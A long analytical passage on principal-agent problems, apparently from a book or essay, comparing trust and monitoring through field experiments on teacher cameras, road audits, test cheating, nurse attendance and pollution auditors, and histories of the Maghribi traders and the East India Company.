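Trust can produce the best result or the worst, while control gives a middling result either way. If *p* is the chance that the crew are stewards, trust is worth 10*p* on average and control is worth 5 + *p*. The council should therefore trust the crew only if *p* is more than 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Stewardship theory includes no method for finding *p* before the council chooses, which is a serious gap.

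### Does assuming selfishness breed it?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the economists' assumption of self-interest was dangerous as well as incomplete. In *Complex Organizations* (1986), he argued that people are more selfish where employers measure and reward them individually and where they don't expect to work together for long. An employer who follows agency theory might introduce roughly these arrangements, and so make employees more selfish.

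Sumantra Ghoshal, who taught at London Business School, made the charge more directly in *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices* (2005). Unlike a false theory about planets, a false theory about employees can change how they behave, because it can change how managers treat them. In the council's case, suppose 60 per cent of crews are stewards, but the council believes that only 40 per cent are and therefore controls them all. If a year of this turns half of the stewards into self-interested workers, the true share falls to 30 per cent and control becomes the better policy, so the council sees no sign that it made a mistake.

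Lloyd Strickland's 1958 experiment *Surveillance and Trust* supports part of this story. Supervisors had to watch one of two workers more closely, though both produced the same amount. When the supervisors could later choose whom to watch, they still concentrated on the same worker and trusted him less. Researchers agree less on whether the theory itself makes people selfish. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) found that economics students betrayed their partners in 60 per cent of prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 39 per cent for other students. Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, though the study found some signs that the teaching mattered.

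The charge does not apply to every reader of agency theory. Frooman describes business ethicists who treat the theory as a cautionary tale, proof that exchange cannot work well without ethics. In some experiments, people have put in less effort once somebody controlled them, but rules do not necessarily drive out goodwill. DeMott (2021), in *The Domains of Loyalty*, argues that fiduciary law can strengthen loyalty that comes from other sources, or "crowd in" loyal conduct.

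Economists can also reply that their models do not need selfish agents. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied workers who care about their employer's mission. Suppose a lasting repair is worth 80 to the council and *v* to the crew, which takes pride in it. The crew chooses the chance *e* that the repair lasts, at a cost to itself of 50·*e*². The council pays a bonus *b* if the repair lasts but cannot fine the crew if it doesn't. The crew raises *e* until the extra cost, 100·*e*, equals *b* + *v*. The council's average gain is then (80 − *b*)·(*b* + *v*)/100, which is greatest when *b* = (80 − *v*)/2.

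| Crew's own value of a lasting repair | Best bonus | Chance that the repair lasts | Council's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.8 | 64 |

The more workers care about their mission, the better they work and the smaller their bonuses should be. This could explain why charities and public agencies, which attract people who believe in their work, seldom pay large bonuses. Matching workers to missions is therefore valuable, but workers who believe in a mission may resist a new boss who changes it, as the EPA's staff did under Gorsuch.

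The model does not fully answer Ghoshal, however, because *v* stays the same whatever the council does, and his complaint was that the contract itself can reduce *v*. Suppose the crew's *v* is 40, but offering any bonus would make the job feel like a transaction and cut *v* to 20. The best bonus would then be 30, and the council would gain 25, compared with 32 if it offered no bonus. Economists can add this effect to the model, but they need evidence to know how large it is.

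### Civil servants and health workers

John Brehm and Scott Gates looked for such evidence in American government in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), using surveys of federal employees, observers' records of police officers on patrol, and data on how social workers divided their time. They asked whether effort varied with supervision or with what workers thought of their jobs, colleagues and the people they served. Supervisors' power to punish made little difference. Most of the workers worked hard, and the main reasons seemed to be that they liked the work and that their colleagues worked hard too.

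The difficulty of deterring idleness may explain why supervisors had so little influence. If a social worker values an hour of idleness at 2 units and her supervisor sees one hour in twenty, the penalty for being caught idle must be at least 40 units to deter her. Civil service rules rarely allow a penalty that severe, but none is necessary if she would rather help a client than sit idle.

Brehm and Gates did not assign supervisors at random, so their results could understate the effect of supervision. If supervisors spend most of their time with the idlest workers, close supervision will be correlated with low effort even if it makes those workers try harder. Supervisors may also affect attitudes, since people tend to like their jobs more under a good boss. These officials' dedication is mainly evidence about shirking, since a police officer who loves making arrests will work hard, but perhaps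 not at what the city wants.

If workers' attitudes matter this much, an employer should worry about who applies. Advertising good careers may attract ambitious people in place of those who want to serve. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this in Zambia. In 2010 the government was recruiting people from rural communities for a new paid health worker post. In 24 districts, chosen at random, its posters advertised the chance of promotion to jobs such as nurse or doctor. In the other 24, they advertised the chance to serve the community. Everyone hired had the same job, pay and prospects, so later differences in performance should reflect who had been recruited.

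The career posters did attract applicants who cared less, on average, about their communities. But they also attracted more talented ones, and the selection panels picked people who were both able and public-spirited. Recruits from the two groups of districts were equally public-spirited, but those from the career districts were better qualified. They visited 29 per cent more households. In their districts, about 30 per cent more women gave birth at the local health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower.

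Career benefits therefore drew better health workers. The two groups of recruits had about the same sense of duty and differed mainly in talent, so the experiment doesn't show that duty is unimportant. The result also depended on the panels, because an employer that took applicants at random would have ended up with less public-spirited staff by advertising careers.

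## Does closer monitoring reduce deviation or move it elsewhere?

Even a well-chosen crew works out of the council's sight, so suppose the council fits the crew's lorry with a camera that records when each job starts and ends. Economists would expect less deviation wherever the camera shows accurately what the crew does and the council acts on what it sees. Mitnick's policing paradox suggests instead that the crew will keep better hours but do worse at whatever the camera doesn't record. Writers who emphasize duty would expect a loyal crew to resent the camera and stop making extra effort that nobody had asked for.

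Each of these could be true of some crews. The best way to find out is to measure both monitored and unmonitored conduct, as a few experiments have done.

### Cameras in village schools

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs small village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher stays away. A 1995 study found 40 per cent of its teachers absent. In September 2003 the charity gave cameras to 57 schools chosen at random. A pupil took time-stamped photographs of the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools still received a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

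Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, found that teacher absence averaged 21 per cent in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others over 30 months. A separate team measured absence through monthly surprise visits, which did not affect anyone's pay.

Teachers who turned up for the photographs also seem to have taught. When visitors found a school open, they were as likely to see the teacher addressing the class or using the blackboard in a camera school as in a comparison school. Pupils in the camera schools received about 30 per cent more teaching, and after a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Later, 26 per cent of them had moved on to government schools, compared with 16 per cent of the other pupils. These results are better evidence than the visitors' notes, which recorded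 only what a teacher was doing when the visitor arrived. Teachers occasionally cheated. On 54 of the 1,337 days for which the researchers had both photographs and a surprise visit, the teacher had left in the middle of the day and come back for the second picture.

Teachers may have kept up their effort because teaching took little work once they were at school. They followed a set routine and hardly prepared, and one told the researchers that he planned the day's lessons on his walk to work. The road crew has to put more time into good work because they must wait for each hole to drain.

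The experiment gave the same teachers both cameras and attendance pay, so Duflo and colleagues used the calendar to separate the two effects. A teacher who has worked only five days by the 21st cannot get past ten before the month ends. He will earn 500 rupees whether he comes in or not, though the camera still records his absence. On the first of the next month, his attendance can affect his pay again. Teachers who had missed the ten-day mark were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of the new month than on the last day of the old one. Those who had passed it were equally likely to work on both days. The cameras were running on both days, so the difference presumably comes from the money.

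They also built a model to estimate how often these teachers would have worked with cameras but no bonus. Their preferred version gives about 13 working days out of 22, or 59 per cent, compared with 58 per cent attendance in the comparison schools. On that estimate, cameras alone made no difference, but the model is rough. Other versions give 10 or 11 days. When the charity later raised the bonus to 70 rupees, the preferred version predicted about one more day's work a month, but teachers worked only a quarter of a day more.

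### What the auditors did not check

An Indonesian experiment comes close to the council's problem. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. The state normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before building began that their project was certain to be audited.

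To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road, worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and priced the materials and labour. Olken compared this total with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost without theft, such as sand that blows off the truck, so he built four short test roads to measure this loss.

In the villages that expected no special audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in the audited villages. Other comparisons give a reduction of between 5 and 9 percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the reduction came mostly from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections the auditors made.

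An audit did not make punishment certain, which may explain why officials who knew they would be audited still could not account for a fifth of the money. The auditors found fault with 90 per cent of villages, mostly for problems with ledgers or missing receipts, which are suspicious but do not prove theft. If an audit of a dishonest village produced proof one time in ten, auditing every village would raise a thief's chance of punishment only from 0.4 per cent to 10 per cent. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they mainly had to fear a humiliating public meeting or defeat at the next election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6 per cent.

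The auditors did not check who had worked on the road. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These differences are large, since only about 30 per cent of all households had such work. Officials who could no longer take money so easily may have given jobs to their families instead.

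Olken found suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the hiring of relatives was corrupt. If officials had hired relatives because they trusted them to build a better road, they should also have hired more people with many friends in the village, who have reputations to protect, but he found no such increase. Officials' relatives also tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Even if the hiring was corrupt, it probably offset only part of the gain from closer monitoring, because unskilled labour accounted for about a fifth of road spending and the relatives' wages bought at least some work, whereas the missing gravel did nothing for the road.

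Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages he had 300 or 500 invitations sent out for the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. About 15 more people came to each meeting, and missing wages fell from 37 per cent to 18 per cent of reported wages. Missing materials did not fall, and because materials cost far more than labour, total losses hardly changed. Officials often stole wages by persuading people to work for nothing and then billing the project for their time, so villagers had their own money at stake, but no one in particular loses when a road is short of gravel. McCubbins's "fire alarms" have the same weakness because they rely on people to complain about harm to themselves.

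One kind of monitoring may also displace another. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that inviting villagers substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit. The effect disappeared where there was an audit, possibly because villagers left the monitoring to the auditors. This would explain why Olken found so little effect overall, but dividing up an old experiment can produce patterns by chance, so the result needs a new test.

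### Faking the measure

An agent can also raise the measured result without improving the work being measured. Some teachers in Chicago's public schools altered their pupils' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and stalled the next, and for odd answer patterns, such as identical blocks of answers on many sheets or pupils who failed easy questions but did very well on the hardest. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. In 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under tighter controls. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes but not in the others.

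Cheating increased markedly after fairly small changes in incentives, and Jacob and Levitt thought strict cut-offs were especially likely to cause it. If a school's staff keep their jobs with an average score of 60 but lose them at 59, altering a few answer sheets could save everyone's job. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, some American states made the entire staff of a failing school reapply for their jobs, while California offered teachers as much as $25,000 for large improvements.

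Cheating is worse than the shift that Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted, from teaching curiosity to teaching what the test covers, because a teacher who drills pupils in arithmetic at least teaches them arithmetic. The method detected no cheating in most classrooms, but it is hard to tell how many of those teachers cheated too carefully to be caught.

Workers under pressure may harm one another as well as the employer. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes an experiment in which more than 80 workers made over 6,500 calls to donors. When the employer paid them for their performance relative to colleagues, they produced more than on a fixed wage, but they also cheated a good deal and sabotaged one another's work.

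### Supervisors who excuse everyone

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, by Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, describes a similar scheme that the government of Rajasthan tried with its nurses after the success of the cameras. The nurses' absence rate was about 44 per cent. A non-governmental organisation used time and date stamps to record when nurses were at their posts, and the government was to punish the worst offenders. Under the announced penalties, a nurse who was absent half the time would lose half her pay, and one who kept staying away would lose her job.

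For a few months the government imposed these penalties, and absence fell by about half. Then the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days". The monitoring went on as before, but eighteen months after the scheme began it had no effect, according to Banerjee and colleagues.

Exemptions can undo a scheme without anyone tampering with the records. Suppose a nurse works 12 of a month's 24 days and should therefore lose half her pay. If her supervisor exempts ten of the days she missed, she is counted as missing only two of the remaining 14 and looks fairly diligent. Nurses sometimes have good reasons to be away from their posts, but those reasons are unlikely to have become much more common within a few months.

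J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research centre that ran the trial, concludes that the local health administration did not much care whether nurses came to work. Economists can reply that the supervisors were also agents with badly designed incentives, which is probably true but leaves open who would have given them better ones. The nurses' case is also more direct evidence than the teachers' that observation alone does little, because observers kept recording attendance after the penalties stopped, and absence still rose.

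Even while the scheme improved attendance, the visible sign of a loyal nurse, it did not improve the service or bring in patients. On average, a visitor to a health centre would have found fewer than one patient there, compared with two or three a couple of years earlier. Many people in the district preferred private healers, and a few months of better attendance may not have been enough to change their minds. The result is not quite the policing paradox, which would require the scheme itself to have made the service worse.

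### Does watching people cost goodwill?

Seva Mandir's teachers did not seem to resent their cameras. They generally accepted the principle of being monitored, though many complained about details, such as losing credit for a whole day after working four hours and 55 minutes. Some said that neighbours had stopped giving them other jobs, now that everyone knew a missed day cost them money.

Daniel Nagin and colleagues tested workers' reactions more directly in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, they studied 768 employees of an American telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations. The company checked some of the pledges employees claimed to have won, and in the experiment it varied how much checking the employees could see. Some employees claimed more false pledges when the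 checks seemed to ease off, as economists would expect, but many others did not change their behaviour.

Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, notes that the employees who took advantage tended to see the company as unfair or uncaring. Perrow and Ghoshal would say that bad treatment had made them selfish. Alternatively, people who cheat may like to think that their employer deserves it. Either way, the company was paying to monitor everyone to restrain some of them.

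The best-known evidence that control can backfire comes from a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006). An agent decides how much to do for a principal at his own expense, but the principal can first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. In *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, most principals chose not to impose a minimum, and on average they got more from their agents than those who did.

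The effect on the principal did not steadily worsen as the minimum rose. To see how this can happen, suppose half of all agents are generous and would give 40 if left alone, but only 20 (or the minimum, if higher) when the principal controls them. The other half give as little as they can.

| Minimum | Generous agents give | Selfish agents give | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 20 |
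| 5 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A low minimum is the worst choice because it offends generous agents and gets very little out of selfish ones. A high minimum offends people just as much, but it forces enough out of everyone to make up for the offense.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the low and medium versions of the game three times, with 364 students in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did not reduce effort if both sides had agreed to it. So people may object more to having control imposed on them than to control itself. This could help explain why the teachers accepted a rule that applied to all of them and paid them for good attendance.

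These games last less than an afternoon and involve no real job. A 2023 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary workplaces. They combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but it did increase stress. That average covers many kinds of monitoring, and employers do not always attach pay or penalties to what they record, so the result does not contradict the Indian school experiment, where recording absence appears to have mattered mainly because pay depended on it.

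### When monitoring works

| Study | What the monitor checked | Who applied the penalty | How long it ran | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Time-stamped photographs of the class | The charity, by a fixed pay formula | 30 months, with another check after four years | Absence halved and pupils learned more |
| Olken | Accounts and the finished road | Mostly villagers, at meetings and elections | One building project | Missing spending fell by about 30 per cent, but more jobs went to relatives |
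| Banerjee and colleagues | Time-stamped records of attendance | A health administration that could grant exemptions | 18 months | Absence halved, then returned to its old level |
| Jacob and Levitt | Answer sheets that teachers could alter | School authorities | Every year's tests | Cheating in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms |
| Kosfeld and Falk | Whether the agent met a minimum | Nobody, since the agent could not go below it | One laboratory session | Most agents did less |

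The cameras succeeded because they recorded something close to what the charity wanted. A teacher who has to spend five hours at school with his pupils has little to gain by not teaching them. He also could not change the time on the photographs, whereas a Chicago teacher could change the answers on his students' tests. Supervisors could not excuse his absences under the pay formula, and the nurses' scheme failed because supervisors could excuse theirs. In Indonesia, the auditors were competent enough to give scores that matched those of Olken's engineers, but they rarely found proof of theft and did not check who got the jobs.

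By this reasoning, the council would do better to drill into a few patches each month, as Olken's engineers did, and pay the crew according to the results than to put a camera on the lorry. If the crew cannot guess which patches the council will choose, it has to pack all of them properly. The crew should not choose or pay whoever does the drilling. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

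The difference between the teachers and the nurses may have other explanations. The teachers were on short contracts, and other qualified people were waiting for their jobs, while the nurses were government employees with more political influence. Their opposition might soon have ended a fixed formula too, so discretion may have been only the easiest way to end an unpopular scheme. The teachers in the comparison schools may also have become discouraged when they heard about the cameras, which would exaggerate the cameras' effect. Visits to 39 of those schools just before the experiment found 36 per cent of teachers absent, compared with 42 per cent during it. The rise may be due to chance or the season, but if discouragement caused all of it, the cameras reduced absence by about 15 percentage points, not 21.

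The settings of these experiments also made monitoring more likely to work. More than four in ten teachers were absent and over a quarter of the road money was missing, so even a crude check could help a lot. In an office where most people already work hard, there is less to gain from monitoring and any resentment would matter more, so the policing paradox should be most likely there. None of the field experiments found that closer monitoring had made the principal's goal harder to reach, but none took place in such an office.

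Researchers can also find displacement only where they look for it. Olken could detect the hiring of relatives because his survey asked people whether they were related to officials. In the camera study, nobody recorded what teachers neglected outside school to be there on time, though this may not matter to a charity that wants children to learn.

Even a good scheme may weaken over time. After four years, attendance was 72 per cent in the camera schools and 61 per cent in the others, so the gap had shrunk from 21 to 11 percentage points. Nobody had undermined this scheme the way the health administration undermined the monitoring of nurses. The charity still thought it worth extending to all its schools.

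## What becomes of institutions that live with deviation for decades?

The camera schools lost almost half their advantage within four years, and few experiments last even that long. Mitnick claims that institutions manage deviation, buffer it, adapt to it or become distorted by it. His claim concerns much longer periods, so most of the evidence has to come from history. Early long-distance merchants are a good test because they entrusted goods to agents they could not watch and might not hear from for months.

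### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, sent goods around the Mediterranean to agents who sold them and returned the proceeds. An agent in Sicily could claim that a cargo had fetched a poor price and keep the difference. Historians know about these merchants mainly from letters that survived in the Geniza, a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif concluded from these letters that the traders had formed a coalition in which every member refused to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them.

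*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) uses a model to explain why a merchant would boycott an agent who had cheated only someone else. Some invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose an agent can either take his pay for the year or cheat and keep 100, and values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. One job in five ends each year for reasons unrelated to honesty. An agent looking for work has an even chance of finding it each season, and earns nothing until then.

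An honest agent's position is then worth about 8.6 times his yearly pay, including the jobs he will probably find later. If every member shuns cheats, he loses all of this by cheating, so pay of about 12 a year keeps him honest. If only his victim turns him away, he soon finds other work and loses about 18 per cent of what his position was worth, so the merchant would have to pay him 64 a year to keep him honest.

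| Situation | Lowest yearly pay that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|
| Only the merchant he cheated would refuse to rehire him | 64 |
| Cheating would halve his chance, each season, of finding his next job | 38 |
| Every member would refuse to hire him | 12 |
| He has already cheated, and all the other members shun him | 28 |

The last row shows why members boycott cheats. Nobody else will hire a known cheat when his job ends, so the job is worth only 3.6 times his yearly pay. He has less to lose than an honest agent and must be paid 28 to behave honestly, while an honest agent needs only 12. Members therefore avoid cheats to save money, even if they feel no loyalty to the victim.

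This depended on news, which the traders spread by letter. It also helped that the members were equals. Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a review of Greif's later book, explains that either of two correspondents could be the principal in one deal and the agent in the next. A trader whom the others shunned would therefore have lost his agents as well as his employers. In Greif's best-known example, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem who they believed had embezzled money, and resumed only after he had compensated his victim.

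Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, deny that the coalition existed. They find that none of the examples offered as evidence shows such a coalition, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped keep one another honest, but it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders.

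Greif answered in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that courts had only a marginal role in long-distance agency. He based this on a quantitative analysis of all available primary sources and complained that his critics kept citing legal actions that had nothing to do with trade. In a further reply, *The Maghribi traders*, he rejected each of their empirical claims.

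Counting lawsuits may never settle whether courts or the coalition kept agents honest. Merchants seldom have to sue or boycott when agents believe the threat, so either threat could have worked while leaving few traces in the letters. The looser network that Edwards and Ogilvie accept could also have prevented much of the cheating, since in the example even halving a cheat's chance of finding work reduces the pay needed to keep an agent honest from 64 to 38.

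In both accounts the traders managed deviation for a long time, and neither suggests that it changed their aims. According to Reason, their distinctive role ended because a ruler of Egypt barred non-Muslims from its trade with the Far East. If Greif is right, the coalition did have a hidden drawback. Members would have kept hiring one another at a wage of 12 even when an outsider was somewhat better at the job, because an outsider who could always find work elsewhere would have needed 64 to stay honest.

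### Private trade as pay

A royal charter in 1600 gave the English East India Company a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its ships took six to eight months to reach Asia, so years could pass before the directors in London punished anyone there. At first the Company traded goods between Asian ports as well as shipping them to England. By 1680 it had left this local business, known as the country trade, to individuals. Officers and seamen could fill part of a ship's hold with their own goods as they sailed between Asian ports. The Company's merchants on shore also traded for themselves.

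*Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) argues that private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made the Company's contracts work. Salaries did little, and so did the bonds that employees posted before going abroad.

Suppose a Company merchant can take a bribe of 100 for buying bad cloth, and has one chance in four of losing his post for it. The post must be worth at least 400 more than his next best job to deter him. A salary 5 a year higher than he could earn elsewhere gives him only 50 over ten years. If the post also lets him make 60 a year by private trade, he stands to lose 650 and will refuse the bribe. The private trade works as an agency rent, and the Company pays little of it in cash because the money comes mostly from his customers.

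Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect an employee on a fixed salary to have little freedom to do business of his own. The Company gave its employees a great deal of this freedom, which could make sense only because it could dismiss them. Even so, private trade gave them a constant reason to put their own cargoes first.

Oaths were hardly more effective than bonds. Edward Barlow, first mate of a Company ship in 1682, wrote that the Company had required an oath and a large bond not to trade in the goods it reserved for itself. He left it to his colleagues' consciences whether they had kept the oath, and later traded privately as a captain.

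### What the captains found

Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, think private trade also gave the Company a connected market it had not planned. They mapped the routes of more than 4,500 voyages between 1601 and 1833. Captains did not record their own misconduct, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it when a ship stayed in Asia longer than average and revisited ports. By this test, 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764 were private trading voyages.

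Asian trade at the time consisted of separate regional markets. Without the private voyages, the Company's network for 1712, 1720 or 1728 breaks into two unconnected parts. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations does much less damage. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to call at ports new to the Company. Each link carried news of prices and goods, and gave the Company another source of supply if one failed.

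Some of this result follows from the way they identified private traders. A ship that stays longer and doubles back will usually connect more ports than one that sails straight home, whatever its captain is doing. But ships could have doubled back within a single region, and the private voyages linked regions that other ships left separate. Captains on these voyages also tended to have more experience of the regions they were visiting, which suggests that the long stays were deliberate. (Inexperienced captains stayed too long by accident.)

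The Company's directors permitted private cargoes but fought the delays that came with them. They hired their ships and had to pay the owners when voyages ran late, and these charges may have reached 36 per cent of a season's profits. They demanded speedy passages and offered bonuses to captains who returned on time. Emily Erikson told Columbia Magazine that captains were trading for themselves by 1620 and that their misconduct was sometimes punished. Even so, the Company could not stop captains from making long stays, because the private trade it allowed made those stays profitable.

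Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, shows what this could involve. In 1746 he landed at Tamborneo, probably on or near Borneo, where no Company ship had called before. On his last voyage, which began in 1752, he spent about three months on the coast of Madagascar. There he exchanged guns and alcohol for slaves, among other things, and took 74 enslaved people aboard, although the Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. He later missed the sailing season, and the Company paid for another year in Asia. Its accounts would include that expense as a loss from deviation, but not the far greater harm to the people he enslaved.

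The Dutch East India Company, a larger rival for much of the seventeenth century, tried to keep the country trade for itself and ran its Asian business from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman argue that strict control hurt the company in the long run. Officials at Batavia concentrated on existing income and failed to pursue direct trade with China, and Batavia became a centre of corruption. Dutch employees also found they could send money home through the English, which weakened their own company's controls. The two companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but it suggests that suppressing deviation can also distort an institution.

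### From trading company to government

The Company's merchants on shore changed it more than its captains did. Local rulers had granted the Company favourable tax terms, and its merchants used these terms to evade tax on their own goods. On a standard account that Erikson and Bearman summarise, this drew first the Company and then the British government into local politics, and neither could withdraw. In 1757 the Company's army won the Battle of Plassey, in Bengal, and the Company began to acquire an empire. If that account is right, this is an extreme case of institutional distortion, because a company set up to buy pepper and cloth ended up governing millions of people.

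The Dutch company also came to rule territory, though it had refused to let its employees share in the country trade. The English were also fighting the French in India. Private trade may therefore have hastened the English Company's conquests without being necessary to them.

Plassey also made control easier, which allows a rough test of how quickly an institution changes its old practices. With the resources of a government, the Company brought its captains under control within about a decade, and its ships began to visit fewer ports, which is close to what the simple economic model predicts. But shipowners had long been able to sell captaincies as heritable property, and the Company did not fully reform this practice until the 1780s. Change was slower where people owned something that depended on the old arrangement, as we would expect from Mitnick's theory.

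Misconduct continued under Company rule. In *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858*, Choi (2016) treats this misconduct as a spur to the growth of the Company's government. Historians still disagree about how far the Company enforced its penalties.

The English Crown had similar trouble with its governors in colonial America. The political scientist Sean Gailmard argued in 2017 that the separation of powers there helped the Crown manage them. A governor might take so much from the settlers that they stopped investing, which left less for the Crown. An elected assembly that could refuse him money would restrain him at no expense to the Crown. The assemblies outlived this purpose, and in the 1770s many of their members led the resistance to the Crown. Gailmard's argument explains why the Crown might have accepted such assemblies, though settlers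 also wanted them for their own reasons.

### Auditors who worked for the factories

A principal who cannot watch an agent may hire a second agent to check the first. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered many of the state's potentially most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. An auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. Under the court's rules, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

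Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Independent engineers then took their own readings at the same places, usually within a few weeks of the auditors.

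The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run more cleanly that day, which might explain part of the gap but not why so many readings fell in one narrow band. The engineers also found more factories with very low pollution than the auditors had reported, presumably because it was cheaper for auditors to make up a typical reading than to take a real one, even when the factory was clean.

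Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price the two agreed | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineers, who repeated one reading in five |
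| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and as little as 35,000 for the rest |

Under the reform, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them. A few dishonest firms therefore cannot explain the false reports under the old system. Some falsification continued under the reform. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, while the engineers put the true share at 14 per cent.

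Six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the other group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for some of this difference, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

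The reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Two years is also too short to show whether the engineers would eventually have colluded with the auditors. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. That arrangement is also a concern in audits of AI developers.

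### When going through the motions becomes the job

Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, yet the system had run for 13 years. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but they lost.

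The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this kind of ceremonial compliance in 1977. To gain legitimacy and support, organisations adopt the rules and offices that outsiders expect, but they keep their daily work separate. They avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and take one another's good faith for granted. In Gujarat, factories needed a report on file, auditors needed fees, and the regulator could say that audits were taking place. An auditor who charged 40,000 rupees to take real measurements would have lost customers to one who charged 24,000 to report convenient figures.

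In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second kind of gap, in which people follow a procedure faithfully but it no longer serves its purpose. Suppose cold asphalt once ruined a winter's repairs, so the council made the crew record the temperature of every load. Ten years later the supplier uses heated lorries and no load arrives cold. The crew still takes the temperature, the clerk still files it, and a manager still reviews the files each month, though none of this makes the patches last longer.

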